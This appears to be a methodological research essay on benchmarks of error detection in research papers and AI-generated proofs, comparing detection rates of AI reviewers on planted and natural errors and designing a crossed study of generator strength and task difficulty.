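Detection was higher for blatant errors than for subtle ones in every row. After correction for multiple comparisons, a test for a steady rise in detection as errors became more blatant was significant in four of the eight rows: citations in both fields, and numbers and mathematics in machine learning. The result for numbers in astrophysics fell just short of significance.

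General issues don't follow the scale because the "subtle" ones were typos and repeated words, which are easier to spot than a conflict between methods and results. The labels partly describe how much an error matters, and an error that matters little can be easy to see. The bugs planted in ChatGPT's code also didn't follow the scale, because they were more severe and harder to catch than the bugs people had already found.

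Severity is also tied to the kind of mistake. A subtle mathematical error might flip the sign of a minor term, while a blatant one could add quantities with different units. Comparing the two within the same paper controls for differences between papers, but the result still reflects every difference between a flipped sign and a unit mismatch, not just severity.

Four errors in one copy might interfere with each other, for instance if a blatant one distracts reviewers from a subtle one. Zubeldia and colleagues could check for this because they had assigned the severities independently. Reviewers caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, with no clear pattern. But every altered copy had several errors, so the data can't show whether reviewers would do better with only one.

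Detection rates differed much more between reviewers than between error severities. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Two small open-weight reviewers caught less than 3% in either field. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from models by three companies, did best in astrophysics, at 70.6%. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best, at 81.1%.

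How hard an error is to catch also depends on the judge's tools. Skepthical always downloads and reads some of the cited papers, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, a coding agent that could write and run its own checks, caught 91.1% of the numerical errors, compared with 79.1% for the same model given the same instructions in a single call. On citations and numbers, the errors Skepthical caught overlapped with those Claude Code caught hardly more than chance would predict. A single difficulty value per error can't show that different judges catch different errors, so a statistical model of such data needs a term for particular pairings of error and judge.

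### What the clean copies add

The clean copies show whether a high detection rate comes with indiscriminate criticism. Claude Opus 4.7's results on astrophysics papers with three sets of instructions show why this matters:

| Instructions | Planted errors caught | Share of complaints about clean copies judged false |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| 471 words | 52.5% | 19.3% |
| Nearly 6,000 words | 53.3% | 5.2% |

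The two longer sets of instructions are equally good when judged only by planted errors, but the middle-length set had a much larger share of false accusations on the clean copies than the longest set.

This false-positive rate is the share of complaints that are false, so it is not one minus the correct-acceptance rate. On the machine learning papers, the longest instructions cut GPT-5.5's false complaints from 12 to 9 and its total complaints from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%. Calculating *d′* requires the number of false alarms per opportunity, for example the share of sound passages that the reviewer rejects.

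A "clean" copy has no planted errors, but it may contain the original authors' mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore had to sort complaints about clean copies into real issues, false positives and ambiguous cases. This was harder than matching complaints to a record of planted errors. The votes of the three models on the matching panel correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When a similar panel judged whether general complaints about clean copies were justified, the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58.

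Mathematical complaints made up half of all false positives. The researchers decided whether these complaints were justified by using the mathematics module of Skepthical, which was itself one of the systems under test. Skepthical's false-positive rates (2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning) may therefore be low partly because its own module judged its mathematical complaints.

### Two fields and two inserting models

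GPT-5.5 with the longest instructions caught 61.3% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81.1% in machine learning papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted all the astrophysics errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted all the machine learning ones. Field and inserting model are therefore perfectly confounded, and no analysis can determine how much of the 20-point gap is due to each. The machine learning papers were also shorter, with a median of 9 pages against 13, and had fewer displayed equations.

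Zubeldia and colleagues looked more closely at citations, where the contrast between fields was largest. Three models, given the longest instructions and no access to the cited papers, caught 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. Anyone familiar with the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 machine learning errors without opening the cited paper, for instance because a well-known method was credited to the wrong source. Only 4 of the 45 astrophysics errors could have been rejected this way. If machine learning had had the same share of these errors as astrophysics, the models would still have caught 39.6%. The mix of errors accounts for about a quarter of the difference between the fields, and the researchers attribute the rest to the models' better knowledge of machine learning.

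That explanation is plausible, but Gemini may also have written cruder errors than Claude, which would affect both the mix and the detection rate within each group. Skepthical's results count somewhat against this, since its detection of citation errors rose only from 46.7% to 53.3%, and much cruder errors should have raised it more. But Skepthical missed citation errors mostly because it never selected the claims for checking, and cruder errors might not change that. If both models had planted errors in both fields, a researcher could have estimated the two effects separately.

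### Errors written by GPT-5 and by Gemini

Xi and colleagues used two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to insert errors into papers from a single field, machine learning. Each model listed the main claims of 623 papers, then wrote an error to undermine each claim. The final set has 713 paper-error pairs, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5. Five models then searched the altered papers and returned up to ten suspicious passages each. An error counts as detected if any of those passages overlaps with one that the error affects.

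| Detecting model | Errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro caught | Errors by GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

All five caught fewer of GPT-5's errors. Xi and colleagues estimated the difference with the regression

log-odds of detection = constant + detecting model + inserting model,

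leaving out cases where a model searched for its own errors. When all ten passages count, the effect of having GPT-5 as the inserting model is −0.49, with a standard error of 0.11. That would lower a detection rate of 35% to 25%. With one, three or six passages, the estimates are between −0.41 and −0.55.

This term looks like the generator term *G* in the judging model, and its direction fits the idea that abler systems make errors that are harder to catch. In the data of Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote more error-free olympiad solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But only two models inserted errors, so any difference between them could explain the result, most obviously the way the errors were filtered.

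Each model filtered its own errors, discarding those it judged easy to find and then those it found when it searched the altered papers. After a final check that the papers compiled, 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors remained, compared with 32% of Gemini's 4,025. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain why GPT-5's errors were harder to find.

An invented example shows that filtering alone could produce a log-odds gap about as large as the one in the regression. Suppose both models write the same mix of errors, half easy (later detectors catch 80%) and half hard (they catch 20%). One model is a good detector, and its filter removes 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones. The later detectors then catch 32% of what is left. The other model's filter removes only 40% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, and the later detectors catch 44% of what is left. The log-odds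 gap is 0.51, although the two models wrote equally subtle errors.

The two sets of host papers also differ, though they must share at least 90 papers, because their sizes, 448 and 265, add up to 90 more than the 623 candidates. Xi and colleagues don't report the actual overlap, and their regression has no term for the paper, so it doesn't control for differences between papers. Comparing the two inserting models only on shared papers would remove this difference, but the difference in filtering would remain.

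The model that inserted an error also listed the passages the error affected and helped decide whether a detector had found one of them. If GPT-5 was stricter than Gemini in these roles, its errors would seem harder to find. This effect is probably small, since the automatic scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

The ranking of the detecting models depends on how many passages they name. GPT-5 usually named nine and Gemini four. Over the whole set, GPT-5's lead over Gemini is 3.5 points if only the first three passages count and 19 points if all ten do. The set included no clean copies, so the results don't show how much of GPT-5's larger lead comes from better judgement and how much from more guesses.

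### Missing text and altered symbols

Some planted errors are omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found the errors in the first version too easily, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as altering it. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure.

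The best system, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The other seven were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions.

The seven errors that all 11 systems in the results table missed must have something in common. If the systems had missed errors independently, with the same chance for every error, all 11 would have missed a given error about once in 6,500 times. The seven may be hard to see because they involve no wrong statement to notice. Some may also be weak examples of errors, since many sound papers don't mention preregistration either. Litvak spot-checked the errors but did not verify all 100 by hand.

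Omissions matter particularly in AI-written work, since some of the proofs that Abouzaid and colleagues collected skip the hardest step. A set of planted errors that includes only false statements could miss one of the main ways capable systems go wrong.

Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 errors without extended reasoning, and made 512 comments and caught 71 errors with it. Combining systems catches more errors but also combines their false complaints.

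Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their "surface" errors are small changes to the mathematics, such as a different sign or subscript, that a reader could catch within a single equation. The others are false claims, broken reasoning and flawed experimental design or analysis, which require more context to catch. The best combination, GPT-5.5 working through each paper passage by passage, caught 71.6% of the errors overall in the main comparison of 24 papers.

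The surface errors were the hardest to catch. That system caught 85.2% of the experimental errors, 83.3% of the false claims and 70.0% of the reasoning errors, but only 47.3% of the surface errors. Invalid errors explain part of this, because they were concentrated among numerical surface changes and empirical claims. But even if three in ten surface errors were invalid and the system flagged none of those, it would have caught only 68% of the valid ones.

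An error in a single symbol, such as a wrong subscript, may escape notice because the text around it still reads well. The "surface-level" errors that Zhou and colleagues counted in *Variation in Verification*, such as self-contradictions, are much more conspicuous. A study that measures sophistication by surface errors has to specify which kind it is counting.

### Planted and natural errors

Keeping only the planted errors that a model misses can make them harder than natural ones, but it also biases the test toward that model's weaknesses. Suppose models A, B and C each catch half of all errors. A and B agree on 80% of errors, either both catching or both missing them, while C's results are independent of A's. If a researcher keeps only the errors that A misses, C still catches 50% of them but B catches only 20%. B and C catch equally many errors overall, so this gap comes entirely from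 B's similarity to A.

Xi and colleagues exclude A from the comparison, but this doesn't protect B. The problem could be serious for current models, given how much the judging errors of leading models overlapped in Hossain and colleagues' data.

Planted errors can also be too easy for AI judges. Nguyen and colleagues used one language model to write the errors and another to screen them, and they warn that the resulting errors may be the kind that language models readily notice. Detection rates would then overstate how well AI judges catch the errors that matter most to human experts. Since these biases work in opposite directions, we can't assume that a detection rate on planted errors holds for natural ones.

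A benchmark of real mistakes avoids the artificial writing but has a selection problem. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPOT contains 91 errors in 83 manuscripts, all acknowledged by the papers' authors. Such a collection can include only errors that the authors missed when writing the paper and that somebody later noticed.

Whether this makes the errors easier or harder than average depends on how many people missed them. In the earlier example, a checker catches easy bugs 80% of the time and hard bugs 20% of the time. If one reader missed a bug and the next caught it, the bug is equally likely to be easy or hard, as in the original pool. If three readers missed it before a fourth caught it, there is a 94% chance that it is hard.

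In SPOT, too, the host work can contain unrecorded errors. Zhang and colleagues report that experts found a real mistake in units that was not among the 91 recorded errors. A judge who pointed it out would have been marked as giving a false positive. For both kinds of benchmark, experts have to examine the complaints that match no recorded error before anyone can say how many are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a direct comparison of artificial and real material. CiteAudit tests whether software can recognise invalid references, using one generated collection and one from the real world. The software caught 97.1% of the invalid references in the generated collection and 95.1% in the real one, but the share of flagged references that were actually invalid fell from 94.7% to 74.9%. Some of that fall could be because the real collection had a smaller proportion of invalid references.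 Still, a test on generated references alone would have greatly overstated how often the software is right when it flags a real one.

### From severity to the strength of the generator

In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the same model wrote the subtle, clear and blatant errors within each field and put them into the same papers. The comparison can therefore show that AI reviewers miss more errors of certain kinds, but not whether a more capable system makes more errors of those kinds.

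Making that connection requires a separate study of the errors generators actually make. Suppose judges catch 55% of subtle errors and 70% of blatant ones. If 80% of a strong generator's errors are subtle and 40% of a weak generator's are, judges will catch 58% of the strong generator's errors and 64% of the weak generator's. The 15-point difference between subtle and blatant errors produces a 6-point difference between generators. This calculation assumes that a subtle error is equally hard to catch whichever generator made it.

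Researchers can test the role of the generator more directly by varying who writes the error, as Xi and colleagues did, but applying the same filter to every writer's errors. They can also plant the same mistake in a weak system's proof and a strong system's proof of the same theorem. If judges miss it more often in the strong system's proof, the surrounding text must make it harder to notice. None of these testbeds makes that comparison. Their hosts are all papers by researchers, apart from the code by ChatGPT.

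Planted errors could also fill the empty cells of a crossed design, where a strong generator makes no mistakes on easy tasks. But the judge would then be looking for a mistake that the generator might never make. The result would show how well the generator's style conceals someone else's error, whereas the generator might have built its whole argument around a mistake of its own.

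## Designing one study that estimates both effects

One study can combine a crossed design with planted errors. The example here is invented, with enough detail to work out the study's cost and precision.

A researcher picks 60 tasks, 20 easy, 20 medium and 20 hard, based on how often a separate panel of solvers fails them. The panel takes no other part in the study. The researcher also ranks six generators, from A (the weakest) to F (the strongest), by their pass rates on a different set of tasks. Each generator attempts every task until it has produced one correct and one incorrect output. This gives 60 × 6 × 2 = 720 outputs, each known to be correct or incorrect. Judges decide whether each output is correct and, if they reject it, say where the error is.

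### Assigning outputs to judges

Each judge reads only one output per task, 60 in total, so 12 judges cover the whole grid once. With 36 judges, every output gets three readings. At 20 minutes each, the 2,160 readings take 720 hours, or 20 hours per judge.

Every task has 12 versions, one correct and one incorrect output from each generator. Judges rotate through the versions. On the first task, judge 1 reads A's correct output, judge 2 reads A's incorrect output, judge 3 reads B's correct output, and so on. On each later task, every judge moves one version down the list, returning to A's correct output after F's incorrect output.

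| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A, correct | A, incorrect | B, correct | B, incorrect |
| Judge 2 | A, incorrect | B, correct | B, incorrect | C, correct |
| Judge 3 | B, correct | B, incorrect | C, correct | C, incorrect |
| Judge 12 | F, incorrect | A, correct | A, incorrect | B, correct |

After 60 tasks, each judge has read five correct and five incorrect outputs from every generator. If tasks 1 to 20 are easy, 21 to 40 medium and 41 to 60 hard, each judge also reads ten correct and ten incorrect outputs in each band. A harsh judge therefore affects the results for all six generators about equally. The judges work through the tasks in different random orders, so they can't notice the alternation and fatigue doesn't build up on the hard tasks. For the second and third sets of 12 judges, the researcher renumbers the tasks at random within each band,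 so those judges read different combinations of outputs.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, call this arrangement counterbalanced. Its drawback is that a judge's special familiarity with a task can't be separated from the effect of the version that judge happened to get. If judge 7 once wrote a paper on the topic of task 12, the generator whose output judge 7 reads for that task will look slightly easier to judge. Over many judges and tasks, this adds noise but doesn't favour any generator.

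### The regression and the comparisons behind it

Let *D* be −1 for an easy task, 0 for a medium one and 1 for a hard one. Let *S* be the generator's strength, running from −1 for A to 1 for F in equal steps. As in the signal detection model, *t* is +½ for a correct output and −½ for an incorrect one. Then

log-odds of acceptance = *L* + *t* × *Q*

*L* = *l*₀ + *l*₁*D* + *l*₂*S* + *l*₃*DS* + random terms

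*Q* = *q*₀ + *q*₁*D* + *q*₂*S* + *q*₃*DS* + random terms.

*L* is the judge's general willingness to accept outputs. *Q* is how much higher the log-odds of acceptance are for a correct output than for an incorrect one. The data identify each part through a different comparison:

| Part of the model | Comparison that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty (*l*₁, *q*₁) | The same generators' outputs on easy and hard tasks |
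| Strength (*l*₂, *q*₂) | Different generators' outputs on the same tasks |
| Interaction (*l*₃, *q*₃) | The gap between strong and weak generators on hard tasks, against the same gap on easy tasks |
| Leniency or discrimination (*L* or *Q*) | Correct outputs against incorrect ones from the same generator and band |
| Judge | Different judges' verdicts on equivalent sets of outputs |
| Judge by generator | One judge's verdicts on one generator, against what their separate averages predict |
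| Single output | Agreement among the three judges who read it |

Setting *t* to −½ gives the effects on error detection. Each step up in difficulty lowers the log-odds of rejecting an incorrect output by *a* = *l*₁ − ½*q*₁, and each unit of strength lowers them by *b* = *l*₂ − ½*q*₂. For example, if *l*₂ is 0.5 and *q*₂ is −1, then *b* is 1 and strength has no effect on the acceptance of correct outputs.

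The random terms represent differences between tasks, generators, judges, single outputs, and pairings of judge and generator that *D* and *S* don't explain. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a similar model to study how well language models' mathematical ability transfers between languages. Its random terms ensure that each effect is tested against the right kind of variation. Here, the effect of strength is tested against the differences between generators of equal strength, and the effect of difficulty against the differences between tasks in the same band.

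That study also measures how much the unexplained variation shrinks when the model includes properties of the languages. A researcher studying judges could do the same with the length or polish of the outputs. If adding length removed most of the unexplained variation between outputs from the same generator, length would be a good candidate for why some errors are hard to catch.

The model has no judge-by-task interaction because each judge gives only one verdict per task. *DEPART* (2026), which also compares models across languages, leaves out a three-way interaction for the same reason.

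### The same error in two texts

Some of the 720 outputs may not exist. If F fails an easy task once in 200 attempts, then 64 attempts per task, the number Zhou and colleagues used, will produce at least one error on 27% of easy tasks. About 15 of F's 20 easy cells would then have no incorrect output. More attempts would help if software can check the answers. If experts have to check them, at the two and a half hours per solution that Pandit and colleagues needed, finding a single error could take 500 hours.

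The gaps don't occur at random. The few easy tasks that F gets wrong may be misleading in a way that also fools judges. Regression software can usually handle a table with gaps, but Judd and colleagues point out that the estimates are then unbiased only if the data were lost at random, which they consider highly dubious. Comparing generators within the tasks they both fail avoids part of the problem, but gives little information about the easy band.

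A researcher can plant the same error in correct outputs from a weak and a strong generator, so that only the surrounding text differs. Suppose both generators solve an equation by dividing by *x* − 1, after checking separately that *x* = 1 is a solution. The researcher deletes the check from both solutions and removes *x* = 1 from both final answers. Both solutions now miss the same case for the same reason.

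Natural errors can't separate the text from the error, because a strong generator writes both. On the log-odds scale, if the two influences add up,

gap for natural errors = effect of the text + effect of the error itself

gap for planted errors = effect of the text.

Suppose judges catch 75% of the weak generators' natural errors and 50% of the strong generators', a gap of 1.10 in log-odds. They catch 70% of the planted errors in weak generators' text and 60% of the same errors in strong generators' text, a gap of 0.44. The surrounding text then accounts for about 40% of the gap for natural errors. The other 60% comes from the strong generators' own mistakes being subtler.

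The unaltered hosts are already in the grid as correct outputs, so the researcher can also compare judgments of the hosts with and without the error. If judges wrongly reject 12% of the hosts from weak generators and 4% of those from strong generators, *d′* is 1.70 for the weak text and 2.00 for the strong text. In that case, the judges distinguish sound from flawed work slightly better in the strong text, and they miss more of its errors only because they accept it more readily.

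Planting in one weak and one strong host per task adds 120 outputs. The three weaker and three stronger generators take turns as hosts so that no result depends on one pair. The rotation grows from 12 versions to 14, and reading everything three times now takes 42 judges and 840 hours. Each side of the planted comparison gets 180 verdicts, so the standard error of the 0.44 gap is at least 0.22, and a text effect of 0.44 would only just be distinguishable from zero.

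The errors should vary in kind and severity, with the same mix in each difficulty band, because putting subtler errors into hard tasks would create a false effect of difficulty. The mix should include omissions such as the missing case above, which Litvak found AI reviewers can easily overlook. The hard band can include only tasks that the weak generators sometimes solve, because otherwise there is no correct solution from a weak generator in which to insert an error.

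Natural and planted errors need separate analyses. Suppose judges catch 70% of natural errors in every cell and 85% of planted ones, perhaps because editing leaves traces. If planted errors fill only the empty cells, F's errors on easy tasks will seem easier to catch than all the others. The model will then show an interaction between strength and difficulty that comes entirely from the editing. Planting errors in every band avoids this, because planted errors are then compared only with each other. Estimating how often judges miss the mistakes that strong generators actually make still requires natural errors.

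### Generators are a sample too

Psychologists ran into a related problem with words. Suppose an experiment finds that people remember 20 nouns better than 20 verbs. If the analysis allows for differences between people but ignores differences between words, a few unusually memorable nouns can make nouns in general seem easier to remember. Clark criticised the statistics behind such claims in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, where tests that allowed for differences between people or between words, but not both, could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more.

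The same applies to a claim about strong generators. Generators with equal pass rates can still differ in how often judges catch their errors, because of their style, length or training. Suppose the standard deviation of these differences is 5 percentage points. A comparison of one strong generator with one weak one then has a standard error of at least √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. Adding tasks makes the estimates for these two generators more precise but doesn't show how other generators would do. With five generators of each kind, the minimum falls to √(5²/5 + 5²/5), or about 3 points.

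The fall from 68% to 17% in Zhou and colleagues' study is seven times the larger floor, so variation of this size couldn't explain it. But a 10-point gap between two generators could easily be due to which two the researcher happened to choose.

With the six generators in the illustrative study, the estimated gap between A and F has a floor of about 6 points. Using three generators at each end of the scale would lower that floor to about 4 points, but the researcher could no longer tell whether the effect rises steadily with generator strength.

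Models from the same developer are not independent. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual knowledge, estimates a separate baseline and model-size effect for each model family, and warns that confidence intervals would otherwise be too narrow. Six generators are too few to estimate these family-level effects well, but choosing a weaker and a stronger model from each of three families would at least keep house style roughly constant within each pair.

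A researcher can also treat the generators as fixed. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) does this explicitly for its models, recalculating its results on random resamples of the questions while keeping the models the same. This is legitimate and gives narrower intervals, but the conclusion applies only to those models. That may be enough for a buyer choosing between two products, but finding out whether judging gets harder as AI improves requires a result that extends to generators outside the study.

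The same reasoning applies to replicating a study. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more of them. A replication with new judges but the same six generators could reproduce a result that arose only because those six were chosen.

### More tasks, more readings or more generators

Judd and colleagues show that, in experiments of this kind, adding participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit, which can be low if there are few stimuli. They cite a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 people for them to judge.

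They also advise enlarging the samples whose members each appear in only one condition. A task is either easy or hard, and a generator is either weak or strong, but every judge reads all kinds of output. Adding tasks therefore improves the estimate of difficulty the most, and adding generators improves the estimate of sophistication the most. If tasks in the same difficulty band vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, comparing 20 easy tasks with 20 hard ones has a standard error of at least 4.7 points, and comparing 60 with 60 lowers that minimum to 2.7.

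The next table compares several ways of estimating the gap in error detection between the weakest and strongest generators. It assumes that judges catch 65% of errors and that generators of equal strength differ by 5 points. It also assumes that single outputs vary around their generator's average by 20 points, after allowing for the task.

| Design | Hours of judging | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
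| 6 generators, 60 tasks, one reading | 240 | ±26 points |
| 6 generators, 60 tasks, three readings | 720 | ±22 points |
| 6 generators, 180 tasks, one reading | 720 | ±20 points |
| 12 generators, each on 30 of 60 tasks, three readings | 720 | ±16 points |
| 6 generators, unlimited tasks and readings | unlimited | ±17 points |

Twelve generators with 720 hours of judging do slightly better than six with unlimited judging, partly because six generators give a poor estimate of how much generators vary. With six, the margin therefore has to be 2.8 standard errors instead of the usual 2.

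The design with 12 generators is incomplete because only six generators answer each task, three from the weaker half and three from the stronger. Each task still has 12 versions, so the same rotation works. Any two generators share about 14 tasks on average, which keeps them all on one scale.

Even this design is suited only to large effects. Reducing the margin to about 10 points under the same assumptions would require around 30 generators, each answering 30 tasks, and 1,800 hours of judging.

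Studies of human ratings have reached different conclusions about whether to collect more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were consistently more stable when *n* documents were rated once each than when half as many were rated twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 ratings per item could be the better use of a fixed budget. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that the better choice depends on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026) summarize that work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, and advise using more items to match a majority vote and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

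An error-detection rate is an average over outputs with known verdicts, so the argument for more items applies. The table shows an advantage for 180 tasks over 60, but it is small and doesn't account for the time needed to establish the verdicts. At Pandit and colleagues' rate, checking 720 outputs takes about 1,800 hours and checking 2,160 takes about 5,400. Unless software can supply the verdicts, adding readings is a better use of time than adding tasks.

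The readings are not independent, because each judge supplies 60 of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), using 350 chatbot conversations all rated for safety by the same 123 people. In a simulated comparison of two models with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout. For comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, keeping track of the batches raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

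AI readings cost little, and each can start without memory of the last, so every judge can read all 720 outputs. The main constraint is then the number of independent judges. On MT-Bench questions with the benchmark's own scoring instructions, Anand found that two judges scoring 30 tasks were as reliable as one judge scoring 77. Judges from different model families also disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjustment for how they used the scale. A panel of six models from one company would therefore miss much of the uncertainty.

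### Expertise and time limits

Choosing judges with similar expertise reduces noise but limits the conclusion to judges like them. The choice can also change the size of the effects. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, AI judges' accuracy rose almost linearly with their own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%, and in the other subjects it hardly rose. Strong judges' advantage over weak ones in catching errors also shrank as the generators got stronger.

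A study that used judges with only one level of expertise could find a large or small effect of difficulty, depending on that level. The researcher should measure each judge's ability on separate tasks and include its interactions with both *D* and *S* in the model. The sets of 12 judges should have similar ranges of ability.

Few experts can judge 60 tasks from several fields. The study can instead divide the tasks into three fields of 20, with easy, medium and hard tasks in each field, and assign 12 specialists to each. Every specialist then reads 20 outputs, which takes under seven hours, and together the 36 specialists cover the grid once. All six generators appear in every field, so they can still be compared. Judd and colleagues recommend splitting the material among groups in this way when each response is burdensome, because the study can then include more stimuli without giving each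 participant more work.

A time limit can make errors in longer proofs harder to find. If F's proofs are twice as long as A's, a judge with 20 minutes has half as much time per page for F's work. The judge may then miss more of F's errors, which would matter to an editor with busy referees but wouldn't show that F's mistakes are subtle. Giving a random half of the 36 judges 40 minutes would add up to 360 hours and show whether the gap between strong and weak generators narrows with more time. Judges should also record when they finish, because the time limit can't explain missed errors if nobody reaches it.

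### Decisions to make before judging starts

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the generator. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well AI judges find flaws in chains of reasoning, including missing steps. The judges caught 31% of missing steps with a general instruction and 79% with one that listed the types of error, and wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains in both cases. With an instruction aimed at missing steps, they caught 90% but flagged half the sound chains. *d′* was about 0.35, 1.65 and 1.28 respectively, so the judges discriminated best with the list of error types, although they caught more missing steps with the targeted instruction. A researcher who tried several wordings and reported only one could make an effect grow or disappear.

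The study also needs a rule for missing verdicts. Anand found that some reasoning models returned empty replies when the limit on output length was too low, which removed a judge from the data without warning. Zhou and colleagues counted an invalid reply as half an acceptance. That is neutral if the failures are random, but a judge that reaches the limit mostly on long proofs will appear to be guessing on those proofs. The researcher should report how often verdicts are missing for each generator and band, and repeat the analysis with all missing verdicts counted as missed errors.

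The researcher should use simulation to choose the sample size. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (2021) explains that models with several random terms have no practical formula for the chance of detecting an effect. The researcher instead generates data with known values of *a* and *b*, fits the planned model, and repeats this a thousand times. Runs with *b* set to zero show how often the analysis finds an effect of sophistication that isn't there. Runs that leave out some of F's easy errors show whether the empty cells bias the estimates.

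Simulation also shows whether the software can fit the full model. Judd and colleagues generally favour including every random term that the data can identify. If the fit fails, they suggest dropping higher-order interactions that are probably negligible. Deciding in advance the order in which to drop terms prevents a researcher from removing them until *b* becomes significant.

Finally, the researcher should state the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose that is a 10-point difference in error detection between the weakest and strongest generators, and the study with 12 generators estimates a difference of 4 points with a margin of error of 16. That result is compatible with no effect and with an effect of 20 points, twice the smallest that matters, so it would be a mistake to report it as evidence that sophistication makes no difference.
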